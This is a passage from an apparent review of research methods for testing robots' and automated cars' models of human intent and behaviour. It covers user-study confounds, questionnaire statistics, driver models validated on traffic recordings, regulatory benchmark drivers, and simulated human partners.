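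*Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that tries to change people's goals. Thirty participants walked towards one of four marked points to hand over an object, and a wheeled robot came to meet them. The reactive version moved towards the person's current position, and the anticipatory version towards where it expected them to be 2.5 seconds later. The proactive version steered between the person's predicted destination and the point closest to the robot, to hint that the closer point would be better.

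In 54% of the proactive trials to the two inner points, the person first headed for an outer point, then responded to the robot's cue and changed course without the robot saying anything. In other trials the robot gave way, or slowed down and asked the person to choose.

People may change their goal in response to the robot, which makes it hard to tell whether a prediction was correct. Suppose a robot wrongly infers that someone is heading for point 3 and goes there itself. If the person notices and follows, the prediction will match their final destination and look correct. To avoid this, researchers need to record the person's goal before the robot starts moving, for example by asking them to choose a point in private. They can then count later changes of goal separately from errors of inference.

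People can also adapt to a robot without changing their goal. After five practice trials with each robot, participants in the cup study may have learned to reach sooner for a cup they wanted, or to wait until the arm was out of the way. If so, the recorded times depend on what participants had learned about the robot as well as on the robot's model of them. People can keep adapting over repeated sessions, so a difference measured in the first hour may not last.

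### Separating intent from manner

A change in a robot's model of a person often changes how cautiously, quickly or smoothly it moves. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, show that this can matter even when the robot's knowledge of the goal stays the same. Their participants drove a simulated car that had to swap lanes with a self-driving car before the road ended. The self-driving car chose its actions by maximizing a joint reward:

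joint reward = α × car's reward + (1 − α) × driver's reward

Here α measures the car's selfishness. At α = 1 the car ignores the driver's interests, at α = 0 it ignores its own, and at α = 0.5 it weighs the two equally. The researchers recruited 21 people, kept the 19 who had a valid driving licence, and tested six values of α in 325 recorded trials. Drivers reached their lane significantly sooner when α was 0.6 than when it was 1 (p < 0.05).

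The car had access to the driver's goal in every trial, so better inference can't explain the difference. But if a study compared a considerate car that inferred the driver's goal with a selfish car that did not, drivers would probably merge sooner with the considerate car even if its inferences were useless. The researchers might then attribute the earlier merging to the car's model of intent.

The result can also depend on how a robot uses its predictions, so two robots that make identical predictions about a person can perform very differently. *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* notes that most earlier systems first predict a single goal and then choose an action for it, even though the exact goal is often difficult or impossible to infer in time. A robot that predicts a 60% chance that someone wants the red cup rather than another could instead start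 with a job that keeps it clear of both cups. If researchers change both the model of intent and the planning method, they can't tell which one changed the result.

Several controls can help to separate these explanations, and the cup experiment shows how they would work.

The researchers could log each robot's guess and compare trials where the guess was right with trials where it was wrong. When someone builds the unstable tower, the risk-aware robot has guessed wrong and should lose its advantage. If people still finish sooner with that robot, something other than the guess is helping them. This comparison is imperfect because people who build unstable towers may also work faster or take more risks in other ways.

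A cautious robot with no model of intent would wait until the person picked up a first cup, then take one they didn't need. It would make no early guess that could turn out wrong. If its hand travelled as short a distance as the risk-aware robot's, avoiding interference wouldn't require a model of risk. If people also finished as quickly, the model would have no measurable benefit in this task. The reactive robot in the circle game was a similar baseline, and the predictive robots beat it.

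The robot could act on a goal it had inferred for another participant. It would move at the same speed, appear just as confident and switch goals as often, but its actions would not depend on the person in front of it. If people did just as well with this robot, the benefit would not come from inferring each person's own goal.

In the cup experiment, giving the robot a goal inferred for another participant would change nothing, because the risk-aware robot predicts that everyone will build the stable tower. Its advantage came from predicting what most people do, not from inferring each person's intent. This control is most useful when people's goals vary. With four equally common goals, a borrowed goal is right only 25% of the time. But if 75% of people build the stable tower and the rest build the unstable one, two randomly chosen people will build the same tower 62.5% of the time (0.75²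 + 0.25²), so a correct inference about one will often suit the other.

In the circle game, comparison with a robot that was given the person's goal showed how much time inference errors added. The same control would also help explain why a new model of intent failed to save time. If people work no faster even when the robot is given their goal, a better model of intent can't speed up the task, and the researchers need a different task or a robot that makes better use of the goal.

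### What "the robot understood me" measures

Most of these studies also include a questionnaire. A typical question, called a Likert item, asks people to rate their agreement with a statement such as "I trusted the robot to do the right thing" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A Likert scale combines several items about the same thing, usually by adding or averaging the answers. Some items are worded negatively, which helps to catch people who agree with everything, and researchers reverse the scores for those items.

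To check that the items in a scale belong together, researchers often calculate Cronbach's alpha:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. Alpha is zero if answers to different items are unrelated, because the variance of the total is then the sum of the separate variances. If people who give a high answer to one item also give high answers to the others, the total varies more and alpha approaches one. With two equally variable items, an alpha of 0.9 requires a correlation of about 0.82 between them.

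Kwon and colleagues report an alpha above 0.9 for each of their scales, which shows that people answered the items in each scale consistently. It doesn't show that a scale called "Understood" measures how well the robot understood them, since items that all measured general satisfaction would also have a high alpha.

Participants in the cup experiment rated the risk-aware robot as significantly more efficient than the noisily rational one (t(9) = 3.01) and tended to prefer it (t(9) = 2.09, p < 0.07). Its ratings for understanding people and for predicting which cups they would take were also higher, but not significantly, even though it guessed the tower correctly about three times as often. With ten people, only a large difference in ratings would have been significant, so the ratings don't show that participants failed to notice the difference in accuracy. Some had clearly noticed the clashes,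 and one wrote that the noisily rational robot "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

The circle game provides better evidence about what such ratings measure, because many more people took part and the researchers knew how accurate the robots were. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues used five scales: fluency, contribution, trust, capability and perceptiveness. The perceptiveness scale had two items, that the robot "perceived accurately what my goals were" and that it did not understand what the person was trying to accomplish (reverse-scored).

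The differences between the robots were about the same on all five scales, including those for how well a robot grasped people's goals and how much it contributed to the team (F = 0.38, p = 0.93, where chance alone typically gives an F near 1). The perceptiveness scale therefore added little information beyond the trust scale. People may have based all their answers on one overall impression of each robot, or they may have judged each quality separately and the robots really did differ equally on all of them.

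To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to vary a robot's understanding separately from its usefulness. They could compare a slow robot that infers goals well with a fast one that makes no inferences. If people say that the fast robot understood them better, the scale mostly measures speed. The connector study by Huang and colleagues came close to such a test. Participants rated a robot that had more false alarms but recovered from them quickly as better at recognising their wishes.

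Ratings can also move in the opposite direction to performance. In the study by Bo and colleagues, trials with the proactive robot took 8.3 seconds longer on average, yet participants rated it higher for its contribution to fluency and for doing the right thing at the right time. They didn't seem to mind the delay, as all three versions of the robot received a median rating of 5 out of 7 for appropriate speed. Neither measure can replace the other, because the extra seconds might matter more than how fluent the encounter felt in a hospital corridor, but could matter less in someone's home.

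### Analysing the answers

Bo and colleagues compared the answers to 24 questions separately. If the three versions of the robot had been equally good and the questions had been independent, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 would have been 71%. A simple correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of questions, which lowers the threshold to about 0.002. The fluency results meet this threshold (p < 0.001), but the finding that the proactive robot proposed better solutions doesn't (p = 0.0054 and 0.0042). Combining related questions into a few scales would have reduced the number of tests and made each measurement less noisy.

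They used a test based on the ranking of each person's answers, which was sensible for single questions because a step from 4 to 5 on a seven-point item may not mean the same as a step from 6 to 7. They also removed four answers as outliers. This is harder to justify, because a 1 or a 7 can be a genuine opinion, but removing four answers out of more than 2,000 is unlikely to have changed much.

A bigger problem is how the researchers interpreted answers about whether the robot seemed to be heading for the wrong goal. These answers did not differ significantly between the three versions, which the researchers took to mean that people saw the proactive robot's detours as intentional. But thirty people might also give similar answers because the question was unclear or opinions were divided. Answers to a separate question support the researchers' interpretation more directly, since participants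 were significantly more likely to say that the proactive robot had influenced their decisions.

Using scales creates another risk, which is counting one opinion several times. In the circle game, each of the 196 participants rated three robots on five scales, which gives 2,940 scores. The tests treat these scores as largely independent, with 2,730 degrees of freedom. But someone who especially likes one robot will probably rate it highly on all five scales, which is closer to one opinion than to five. The preference for predictive robots is so strong that this hardly matters. The smaller difference between the two predictive robots (0.36 points) is less certain than its p-value suggests, and when participants ranked the robots at the end, the accuracy of the inference had no significant effect.

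A more informative question would have an answer that researchers can check. In the screen-based version of the shared-control study described earlier, the researchers paused each trial to ask participants which goal the robot had inferred. They could compare the answer with the robot's estimate, which isn't possible with a rating from 1 to 7. In the cup experiment, the researchers could likewise have asked after each trial which tower the robot had predicted and compared the answer with its log. If participants had answered correctly but still given both robots the same rating for understanding, that would have shown that the scale was measuring something else.

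## Recorded traffic: testing the model on people outside a study

Participants in a user study know that someone is watching them, and many of those described so far drove in simulators or clicked on screens. Drivers filmed by a drone usually don't know about the camera, so they have no reason to please a researcher. A few recordings can also capture thousands of drivers.

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) uses such recordings to test the driver model from Sadigh and colleagues' self-driving car. The user study of that car had only ten participants, all in a simulator.

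### Fitting a driver to each lane change

The recordings show stretches of German motorway about 416 metres long, so each vehicle was in view for about 14 seconds. The researchers automatically extracted all 5,581 cases of a vehicle moving one lane to the left from 57 recordings. They left out moves to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model has no term for that rule.

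The model gives each driver a reward function with four features:

- **Speed:** the squared difference between the driver's speed and the speed they want. The researchers didn't know what speed people wanted, so they used the highest speed recorded for each vehicle.
- **Lane keeping:** a bell curve that peaks at the centre of each lane.
- **Road edge:** a bell curve that peaks just outside the road.
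- **Collision:** a bell curve that peaks at the centre of another vehicle and extends much further lengthways than sideways.

The reward is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a weight that represents how much the driver cares about it. The researchers treated each lane change as a different driver and searched for the weights that made the recorded movement most probable, using a method based on the same exponential rule as the noisily rational model.

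They then put a simulated driver with the fitted weights in the same starting position. Twenty-five times a second, it chose the accelerations with the highest total reward over the next five video frames (a fifth of a second). The fitting method allowed for noise in human driving, but the simulated driver always took the best-scoring action.

### Which manoeuvre, and how it is done

Siebinga and colleagues scored the simulated drivers in two stages. The first, tactical validation, checks whether the model makes the same manoeuvre as the person, such as changing lanes or staying behind the vehicle ahead. The second, operational validation, checks how the model carries out the manoeuvre, for example how much room it leaves.

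They separate the two because an average error in metres can hide a serious mistake. On a motorway, a path that scrapes the car in the next lane may be only a metre or so from a safe one, so a model that predicts the crash would have a small average error, even though no driver would choose that path.

The table shows the manoeuvre-level results. The last column, calculated here, includes the lane changes for which the fitting failed.

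| Result | Number | Share of fitted drivers | Share of all lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the person had | 1,318 | 40.2% | 23.6% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 15.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 593 | 18.1% | 10.6% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| Fitting failed | 2,302 | – | 41.2% |

The "collided" row includes any simulated driver that changed lanes and then hit something, because a self-driving car would respond mainly to the predicted crash.

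For the execution-level check, the researchers compared 1,076 pairs of lane changes with a vehicle ahead. As they crossed into the new lane, the simulated drivers were on average 0.85 seconds behind that vehicle, and the real drivers were 1.05 seconds behind. The simulated drivers were also closing in faster. Their average inverse time to collision, which is higher when a crash is nearer, was 0.47 per second, compared with 0.19 for the real drivers. These averages correspond to crashes about 2.1 and 5.3 seconds away if neither vehicle changed speed.

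Both differences are highly significant, but the standardized effect sizes are only 0.23 for the time gap and 0.30 for the inverse time to collision, so the two groups overlap considerably. A minority of very close calls may account for much of the difference in inverse time to collision. The simulated drivers that stayed in lane behaved less like people. Real drivers tend to drift back and forth around a preferred distance from the vehicle ahead, while most of the simulated ones kept getting closer to that vehicle.

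### Was the idea wrong, or the settings?

The test favoured the model in two ways. The researchers scored each simulated driver in the same situation they had used to fit it, so the model didn't have to generalize. They also gave it the future paths of all the surrounding vehicles, which no real driver knows. The model still crashed or left the road in more than 41% of cases, so it describes motorway driving poorly.

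Other features of the test put the model at a disadvantage, most importantly the planning horizon of a fifth of a second. At the average speed of 29.7 metres per second, a car covers about 6 metres in that time. The researchers capped sideways acceleration at 1.63 metres per second squared, so a simulated driver going straight ahead could move only about 3 centimetres sideways before its plan ended. A person changes lanes to get past a truck several seconds later, but the model's plans were too short to include that benefit. Siebinga and colleagues took the number of planning steps from the earlier car and the length of each step from the frame rate of the recordings. They acknowledge that the horizon is very short but did not test a longer one.

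The failed fits may also have a technical explanation. The speed weight should be negative, because drivers presumably dislike being far from the speed they want, but the researchers let the weights take either sign. When the speed weight becomes positive, the fitting formula can require the logarithm of a negative number, and the search fails. The data strongly favored a positive speed weight in 97% of the failed cases and in none of 100 randomly chosen successful cases.

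The definition of desired speed may be the cause. Someone who drives steadily at 29 metres per second after briefly reaching 31 will appear to prefer not to drive at their desired speed. If the researchers had forced the weight to be negative, many of these fits might have succeeded. The model could then have made the right manoeuvre for anywhere from 24% of all 5,581 drivers, if none of the additional simulated drivers changed lanes, to 65%, if they all did.

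The collision feature was slightly wrong, which caused a different problem. Suppose a driver behind a slow truck moves left into a fairly tight gap. The driver passes through the zone where the model penalizes closeness to other cars, and the fitting program can account for this only by making the penalty very small. When the simulated driver starts behind the same truck, it gains nothing within a fifth of a second by moving left, so it stays in its lane and, with so small a penalty for closeness, runs into the truck. Siebinga and colleagues found this pattern by looking through a random selection of cases, so it's unclear how many of the 875 collisions it explains.

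They blame the features more than the amount of data and recommend replacing distance with time to collision. That is plausible, since drivers accept a small gap more readily when the other car is pulling away. But the study didn't vary the type of feature or the horizon, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The choice of recordings also limits the result, because every person in the sample changed lanes. A rule that always predicts a lane change would score 100%, even though it is a poor model of drivers. The study measures how often the model misses a lane change that happened, but not how often it predicts one that didn't. To measure those false predictions, researchers would have to include stretches in which people stayed in their lane.

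The failure is therefore evidence against these features and settings, not against the general idea that drivers seek reward. That idea is hard to test because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, any behaviour fits some reward function. The model could fail only because it specified its features, horizon and choice rule.

### Reward-based drivers that do better

Two other models keep the assumption that drivers pursue something like a reward, but change what the reward contains.

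In *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework*, Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov (2025) modelled two drivers, one on a motorway and one joining it from a merge lane. Each modelled driver keeps to a plan until the perceived risk exceeds a personal threshold, then looks for a new plan covering the next seven seconds. The driver estimates the risk by assuming that the other car will roughly keep its current speed and acceleration, with uncertainty that grows over time.

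In 898 of 900 simulations, the merging car changed lanes smoothly. In the other two, it turned back and then tried again. When it merged behind the other car, the gap between them was small at first and then widened. This also happens in real traffic, although the researchers had not built it into the model. They also compared the results with an earlier driving-simulator study. In both, the merging car went first more often when it started further ahead, and less often when it was much slower than the other car. However, in three of the nine starting situations, how often the merging car went first differed substantially between the model and people.

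This is weaker evidence than it may seem because the researchers took some settings from earlier work and adjusted others by hand until the behaviour looked human, so they did not test the model on new data. The people in the simulator study also made a single decision rather than negotiating with another driver. The researchers say that suitable recordings of one-on-one merges are lacking because existing recordings usually show many cars at once. Still, in their model, a planner with a longer horizon and a limit on risk can merge without constantly crashing.

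Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, tested their model on recordings, using 92 merges on a US highway. They added social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much people care about their own outcome relative to someone else's. The model expresses it as an angle φ:

driver's total reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

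A driver at 0° is selfish, one at 45° weighs both drivers equally, and one at 90° considers only the other driver. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains from the other's loss. Suppose that letting someone merge lowers a driver's reward by 1 and raises the other driver's by 3. For a selfish driver, yielding totals −1, so the driver refuses. At 45°, the total is 0.71 × (−1) + 0.71 × 3, or about 1.4, so the driver yields. The switch from refusing to yielding happens at about 18°.

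The software estimates the angle by checking which value best explains a car's recent movements, and updates the estimate during the merge. The researchers compared its predictions with those of a baseline in which each driver treats the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. The mean squared error in position fell by 5% when the model treated drivers as selfish but responsive to one another, by 18% with the best fixed angle for each merge, and by 25% with the continuously updated angle. A 25% drop in squared error corresponds to a drop of only about 13% in the typical error in distance.

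The improvement is still evidence that drivers' responses to one another help to predict where they go. It is less certain that the angle measures a social preference. In one example, a driver appears selfish, becomes more considerate while dropping back to open a gap, then selfish a few seconds later when closing it. A stable attitude to other people is unlikely to change that fast. The driver may have dropped back because of traffic ahead, and the angle may simply summarize the car's latest movements. Merging drivers also had significantly more competitive angles than the others, but their lane was about to end, which would make almost anyone push in.

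Siebinga and colleagues also object that a single averaged error is only a rudimentary measure of how well this model captures human behavior. The drivers in the baseline also maximize a reward, so the comparison can't show whether assuming a reward predicts drivers better than assuming nothing about what they want.

### Predicting people without knowing what they want

The simplest such prediction comes from the constant-velocity model, which assumes that people will keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction. If someone has walked half a metre in the last 0.4 seconds, the model predicts that they will walk another half metre that way every 0.4 seconds. It does not account for goals, reward functions or other people.

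*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared the constant-velocity model with neural networks on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places, including university campuses. Each model predicted the pedestrians' movement over the next 4.8 seconds. The constant-velocity model was off by 0.39 metres on average, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 metres for two advanced networks.

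The researchers scored another group of models on the best of 20 guesses. They randomly varied the direction in the constant-velocity model so that it could also produce 20 different guesses. It again had the lowest average error, 0.28 metres against 0.32 for the best network, although that network was more accurate in three of the five places.

Some of the networks' errors came from how researchers had trained them. In one scene, most people walked at right angles to the usual direction in the other scenes, so networks trained on those scenes predicted movement along the wrong axis. When Schöller and colleagues randomly rotated the training paths, a simple network's average error across all scenes fell from 0.74 to 0.42 metres, almost as low as the constant-velocity model's.

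They also gave two networks the true future positions of each pedestrian's 12 nearest neighbours. If people's paths depended heavily on those around them, this should have improved the predictions, but the average errors rose slightly, from 0.42 and 0.41 metres to 0.44 metres for both networks. The researchers conclude that interactions between pedestrians either are too hard for such networks to learn or make little difference on average.

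Most of the recorded people didn't visibly react to anyone, so predicting every near-collision perfectly would improve a model's average score only a little. But a robot most needs a good prediction when someone is about to turn or step aside. The worst constant-velocity prediction that the researchers illustrate is for a pedestrian who suddenly makes a sharp turn.

Goals also matter more for predictions over longer periods. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) describes a model that learns where people tend to change direction and which places they head for next. Its predictions included the pedestrian's final location 95% of the time, compared with 39% for a constant-velocity model. This measure somewhat favours the new model, because it can list several possible destinations and so is more likely to include the right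 one. Even so, a person's current direction is evidently a poor guide to where they will end up.

Engineers still use the constant-velocity model for short predictions. In *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a robot predicts that pedestrians on straight paths will keep their current velocity. If a model of intent can't beat this baseline over a few seconds, its short-range accuracy is not evidence that it is right about what people want, although it may still be right.

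### "Competent and careful" drivers in vehicle regulation

Regulators also use models of drivers. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without a human driving. It contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver, which help decide whether a human could have prevented a crash. If so, the automated system should prevent it too.

One of the situations is a cut-in, when a car from the next lane moves in close ahead. The models need a rule for when a driver realizes the other car is changing lanes, so they too represent how people infer intent from movement. In one model, the driver notices the cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. After a fixed 1.15 seconds, the driver brakes hard if a collision is less than two seconds away. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts both cars' paths, and its driver brakes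 in proportion to the danger.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a US study that had recorded the daily driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. They removed each driver's braking from the recording and kept the car at constant speed until the model applied the brakes. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

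The fixed-delay model braked in 34 events, later than the person in 27 of them, and its median lag behind the person across the 34 was half a second. It crashed in three events, all with the other car moving sideways quickly. A car drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second covers 0.58 metres during the fixed delay, but one moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.7 metres and is largely in the new lane by then. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed. It braked earlier than the person in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds across all 38, and once braked for a car two lanes away.

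Olleja and colleagues conclude that the fixed-delay model is not competent enough and that the Fuzzy Safety Model is probably too careful. Both conclusions are complicated by how the events were selected. All 38 drivers avoided a crash, since otherwise their events would not count as near-crashes, so a model could only match their record or do worse. The original study also found many of the events by looking for signs such as hard braking, so careful drivers who slowed down early would often be missing from the sample. A model that brakes earlier than the drivers in this sample may therefore be braking as a careful driver would.

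In ordinary traffic, the Fuzzy Safety Model often braked for cars that never left their lane, which supports the charge that it is oversensitive. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), which introduced the model, also used real traffic data but found it the most suitable of the four models it compared. How well the model performs depends on which recordings researchers choose and what they count as an error. If a benchmark model brakes too late, crashes that people would have avoided are judged unavoidable, and if it brakes too early, automated vehicles may be held to a standard that no person could meet.

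Newer rules rely less on particular models. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved rules in June that require fully automated cars to drive at least as well as a competent human. A July notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object to the draft regulation on approving such cars. A proposed change to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which explains the rules to manufacturers, would let them choose how to define a competent driver, without treating any one approach as better. They could use a driver model but would have to explain their choice.

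### What a recording leaves out

A drone recording shows where a car went, but not why. A driver who moves left on a motorway may want to overtake a truck, make room for a merging car or get away from a tailgater, and the reward-based model has to explain all three with the same four features. Researchers can't ask the drivers about their reasons and didn't assign them goals, so recordings offer almost no check on the claim about inference. They can, however, test the claim about behaviour on a scale that no user study could match.

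The other cars in a recording also can't react. If a simulated driver pulls out two seconds later than the real one did, the car behind still follows its recorded path, though its driver would probably have braked. Some of the 875 collisions may have happened only for this reason. In the near-crash study, too, the other car completed its manoeuvre whatever the model did.

The same limitation applies to a self-driving car that uses the model. Suppose the model correctly predicts, from recordings of human traffic, that drivers yield to a merging car 70% of the time. Once automated cars start merging based on that prediction, drivers may stop yielding because they learn that these cars always give way, or they may give the cars extra room. Siebinga and colleagues therefore recommend testing a driver model first on recordings and then in trials with a responsive car.

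## Simulated people, and how accurate a model needs to be

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers replace the participant with a simulated person, a program that acts as they expect a human to. They choose this person's goal or reward function, which gives them a ground truth about intent that participants can't reliably provide. They can also repeat an experiment thousands of times and make the simulated person err on purpose. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built simulated cooks that forget a step, repeat one or add the wrong ingredient at a chosen moment, to test whether an AI assistant notices.

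Testing a robot on simulated people can be circular. Suppose researchers program a simulated person to choose between the red and blue cups using the noisily rational model with β = 1, and give the robot the same model. After one movement to the left, the robot will assign the red cup a probability of 0.73, and it will be right in about 73% of such runs. This agreement confirms that the programmers implemented Bayes' rule correctly, but it would occur even if no real person followed the model.

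Fitting the simulated person to human data makes the test less circular, but not fully independent. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) describes a "simulated user study" in which a single program played a cooking game to generate the data for both training and testing. The researchers fitted some of the program's parameters to human play and picked others by hand to make it look human. Preliminary tests with two other kinds of simulated person gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on one program. However, the same team designed all three.

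### A simulated driver who breaks the rules

Researchers can also make a simulated test less circular by having the simulated person violate the robot's assumptions. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) does this with a self-driving car in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a simulated driver is coming up from behind. The car does best if it merges left in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room, because waiting for the driver to pass loses time.

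The researchers compared three ways for the car to learn:

- The theory-of-mind learner assumes that the driver maximizes a reward function, and estimates the weights in that function from observed driving (inverse reinforcement learning). Like Sadigh's car, it also assumes that the driver knows its plan.
- The black-box learner trains a neural network to predict the driver's movements, without assuming that the driver wants anything.
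- The model-free learner doesn't predict the driver at all. It finds out by trial and error which of its own actions earn the most reward.

At first the simulated driver obeyed the theory-of-mind assumptions exactly. The theory-of-mind learner merged in front from the start, although it had only seen the driver alone on the road, because its reward function already penalized collisions. The black-box learner had never seen a driver make room, so it predicted that none would and kept waiting, which meant it never saw one do so. It improved only when the researchers gave it examples from a car that already drove optimally, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the theory-of-mind learner. The model-free learner needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

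This first comparison is circular, which the researchers acknowledge by calling it the optimistic case. They then changed the simulated driver in eight ways. One version couldn't see cars in its blind spots, one planned a single step ahead instead of five, and one panicked and stopped when another car came within two car lengths behind it. The most hostile version tried to stay in front of the self-driving car.

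The theory-of-mind learner still did better at first with every version. The black-box learner caught up in most cases once it had enough data, but never overtook it. Better prediction doesn't explain the theory-of-mind learner's early lead. With the hostile driver, it wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot, so it merged in front. Merging was the better choice over the whole drive, but the car planned only five steps ahead, and a correct prediction over those steps would have made merging look like a bad idea. The wrong prediction therefore made up for the error in planning.

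Some of the changes also made the task easier. A driver who panics or plans poorly tends to go slower, which leaves more room to merge, so a car with the wrong model could succeed easily.

### Why success says little about accuracy

Swamy and colleagues had earlier tried a different task, in which the self-driving car came up behind a driver to get them to change lanes. They dropped it because most wrong predictions still led to the correct plan. Almost any prediction, even a random one, had the driver leaving the lane at some point, so the car drove up behind them whichever model it used.

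Task success is evidence for a model only to the extent that a worse model would have been less likely to succeed. Suppose a car's model of the driver seems equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate before an experiment. If the car would succeed 95% of the time with an accurate model and 90% of the time with an inaccurate one, a success raises the probability that the model is accurate from 50% to only 51%. If the car would succeed just 20% of the time with an inaccurate model, the same success raises that probability to 83%. Comparisons of two physical robots have the same weakness unless the researchers know how well a robot with a badly wrong model would have done.

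The later task fixed this problem, since predicting the driver's reaction mattered to the result. But even there, a wrong prediction led to a better result than a right one, because the car's actions also depended on its planner. The researchers expect that black-box models would usually perform best with enough suitable data, and warn that in other settings a wrong model could do especially badly with a short-sighted planner.

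### When the more lifelike partner trains the worse robot

Swamy and colleagues invented how their driver departed from the model, and real drivers may depart from it differently. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) started from recordings of people instead, and asked whether the simulated people that most resemble the recorded ones also train the best robots.

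The researchers built eight models of drivers from drone recordings of German motorways, and six models of a person handing over an object from 1,281 recorded hand movements. Some followed fixed rules, and others were neural networks that imitated the recordings. Two of the driver models accelerated and steered at random, as a deliberately bad comparison. They trained a robot with each model by trial and error. The handover "robot" was only a point in space that had to reach the giver's hand.

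The researchers used several measures to compare simulated movements with human ones. The Fréchet distance compares the average and spread of the two sets. Density is high when simulated movements lie close to many human ones, and coverage is the share of human movements that have a simulated one nearby. Average pairwise distance measures how varied the movements are. For features such as speed, the researchers compared the simulated and human distributions using Kullback–Leibler divergence.

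They then let each measure choose a training partner and calculated its regret:

regret = (score of best robot − score of robot trained with the chosen model) / (score of best robot − score of worst robot)

A regret of 0 means the partner that scored best on the measure trained the best robot, and 1 means it trained the worst. In the first four rows of the table, each path is summarized by a few numbers (its principal components), and the ranges come from varying how many components the researchers kept.

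| Measure used to choose the partner | Regret, driving | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density | 0.01, once 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Coverage | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Average pairwise distance | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Match in speed | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Match in acceleration | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Average match over all features | 0.00 | 1.00 |

No measure worked reliably in both tasks. Choosing by the average match over all features gave the best partner for driving and the worst for handovers. When the researchers summarized the paths with a neural network instead, the regret from using the Fréchet distance in driving ranged from 0.00 to 0.85 depending on the network's size, which is unrelated to how people drive.

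The winning driver model was a simple neural network that copied human drivers. Averaged over all the features, it matched the recordings better than any other model, although others came closer on speed and acceleration. Yet it had a crash rate of 63% and often left the road. The rule-based models almost never crashed and looked more like real traffic to the researchers. So a model can match the recordings closely on average, drive terribly, and still be a good training partner for a robot. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners teach a robot to cope, as long as the difficulty has some structure. The random drivers crashed even more often, and the robots trained with them did poorly.

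This explanation is plausible for driving, but the test was biased towards it. The researchers built a second set of the same eight types of model from other recordings, then averaged each robot's score over all eight. Five of those types, including the two random ones, crashed in more than 40% of cases in the first set, so practising with bad drivers prepared a robot well for the test, but not necessarily for driving on a motorway. A separate test avoided this problem by using only one careful rule-based driver. The robot trained with that type of driver scored 26.9, and robots trained with five other types all scored higher.

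The regret scores also have limits. They depend on a measure's top choice among only six or eight models, so a measure can look perfect by luck. The baseline that the researchers call random selection is the average regret over all the measures, which is not what picking a model at random would give. The results show that the model that most resembles recorded people is not always the most useful training partner, but since no robot in the study was tested with people, they don't show which robot would work best with them.

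### Accurate about what?

In the paper with the tea-making and dish-rack examples, Markkula and Dogar offer a way to make sense of such results. They argue that a model of people should be accurate only about those aspects of behaviour that determine whether an interaction succeeds, and their argument has three steps:

1. The purpose of the model is a successful interaction, which means one that is safe, efficient and satisfying for the person.
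2. In any situation there is a range of things a person would like to do and a wider range of things they could manage to do. A robot that pushes someone out of the first range makes the interaction worse. If it pushes them out of the second, for example by requiring them to react faster than a human can, the interaction may fail.
3. A model therefore needs to be accurate about whatever keeps the robot from doing this, and it can be crude about everything else.

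When one car follows another, a model of the car ahead may only need to reproduce the speeds and gaps typical of human drivers, without describing what the driver sees or how they decide. But if an automated car uses the model to predict traffic, the modelled car also has to brake too late or too hard now and then, or the automated car will not be cautious enough. For merging, the modelled drivers would probably also need to stick to a goal, signal it, respond to other drivers' signals and follow local customs about who goes first.

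The required accuracy also depends on what happens if the model is wrong. A poor model of how people pass each other at home may annoy the participants in an experiment and mean the designers have to try again, while a poor model in an automated car could kill someone.

The argument is persuasive but hard to apply, because nobody knows in advance which aspects matter. Markkula and Dogar admit this and call it a research question in its own right. For tasks that people already do together, they suggest asking how far one could simplify some aspect of a person's behaviour before the interaction turned out differently. The answer is only a hypothesis, and they describe their own list for merging as one. Training a neural network on recordings doesn't settle which aspects matter, because it can predict people well on average while leaving it unclear which of its errors would be harmful.

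Jiang and colleagues found that, for handovers, choosing the partner that best matched the curvature of human hand movements gave the best robot, and choosing by speed gave the worst. For driving, choosing by the distance to the car ahead worked best. A designer might explain these results afterwards, but the researchers could find them only by training all the robots first.

Markkula and Dogar propose removing parts of a model one at a time, both in simulation and in experiments with people, to see which ones change the outcome. Simulation alone can only show the importance of things already built into the simulated person. For example, removing anger from the model won't change the outcome if no simulated driver ever gets angry at being cut off.

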